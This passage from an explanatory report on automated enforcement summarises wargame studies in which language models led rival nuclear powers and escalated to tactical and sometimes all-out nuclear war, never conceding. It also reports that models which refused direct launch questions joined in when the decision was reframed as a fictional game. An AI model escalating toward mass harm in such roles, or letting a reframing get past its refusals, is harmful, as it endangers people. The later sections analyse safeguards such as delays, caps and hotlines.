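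In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) then put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

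| Model | Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest option chosen was to return to the starting position, in 6.9 percent of moves. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and conflicts accelerated when both sides found each other credible. This weakens the idea that making threats more believable is enough to keep the peace. Two systems that never concede will also struggle to end a conflict that began with an error.

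GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game. With one, it used these weapons every time and won 75 percent of games. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the two effects.

The game also included accidents that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew that this was a mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated its choice, which was an expanded nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn.

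These results are weaker evidence about real crises than they may seem. There were only 21 games, no people played the same scenarios for comparison, and every game ended with a winner, which may have rewarded boldness. The models had only the information provided in the game, and no real city was at risk. Stronger models have since replaced all three. The results are a reason not to assume that a capable model will be cautious, but a government cannot use them to estimate how often a current model would escalate.

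A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes is not much of a safeguard either. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, would not answer when asked directly whether to launch. When the same decision was a move in an academic game about a fictional resource called oranium, all nine models in the study took part.

### Designs that slow escalation

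A delay between the report and the punishment gives people time to find a mistake. Suppose investigators take two days on average to expose a false report, and their chance of exposing it is the same in every hour until they do. A one-day delay then prevents 39 percent of mistaken punishments and a week prevents 97 percent, while a second week adds less than 3 percentage points. Snapback's 30-day wait led to a provisional deal on inspections in 2025, though not to a settlement. A delay does little harm when the punishment is an embargo, but a violator could use it to finish a weapon or to move money that nobody has frozen.

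Delaying an automatic response until a fixed time also creates a deadline. Six of Payne's 12 games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit, and two of those six ended with nuclear strikes on the final turn. Real governments may be more careful. A treaty could still reduce the danger by extending the delay for as long as the accused state cooperates with inspectors.

Graduated penalties start small and rise if the violation continues. They can damp a feud if the steps are the right size. The tenth reply has about a tenth of the force of the first blow if each reply is 20 percent weaker than the last, but about six times the force if each is 20 percent stronger. Graduated penalties also give a violator a reason to stop early. Under a flat penalty, a state that is slightly over a computing limit loses nothing more by going far over it.

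The best-known evidence for graduated penalties comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). She found that communities that successfully shared fisheries, pastures or irrigation water over long periods usually punished first offences lightly and repeated or serious ones more heavily. But villagers can easily monitor each other and have to go on living together, unlike many rival states. The experience of 1997 and of China suggests that the steps should be far enough apart for each to take effect before the next one is due.

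A cap limits what a machine can impose without a new human decision. In the earlier example, a violator gained 10 and lost 40 if punished, monitors caught half of all violations, and a reluctant alliance punished only four reports in ten. Suppose a machine imposes a penalty of 7 after every report, and governments decide whether to add the other 33. The violator now expects to lose 10.1 by cheating, which is just enough to deter it, although the machine controls less than a fifth of the penalty. This works only if governments add the rest as often as before. If they treat the automatic fine as sufficient, the expected loss falls to 3.5.

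Evidence that caps on automatic responses prevent escalation is mostly indirect. GPT-5.2's accidental wars began when it was already close to the top of the escalation ladder, so a cap would have helped only if the accident could not override it. The safest cap is physical, because a system that can freeze accounts but has no connection to any weapon cannot start a war by itself, though its owner's rival might still start one.

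Penalties can also be set to expire unless people renew them. In the six-round example, if both machines had gone back to cooperating after round 4, each side would have finished with 17 points instead of 16. American trading halts expire by default, and in March 2020 every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. Some UN sanctions also expire by default. The Security Council's May 2000 arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea lapsed after 12 months, by which time the two countries had signed a peace agreement. The sanctions that snapback restored on Iran have no expiry date, so a permanent member can veto their removal. But violators have more reason to wait out a penalty if it expires soon.

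Hotlines let a state explain an action before its rival responds. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They are most useful for accidents, which only one side can recognise. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, but did not fire back. India took two days to admit the mistake publicly, and a program that answered every missile with another would have retaliated long before then.

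A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An attacker can also falsely claim an accident, so a state that caused a real one needs to back up its claim. It could open the site to inspectors, pay for the damage immediately, or accept one limited reprisal without retaliating.
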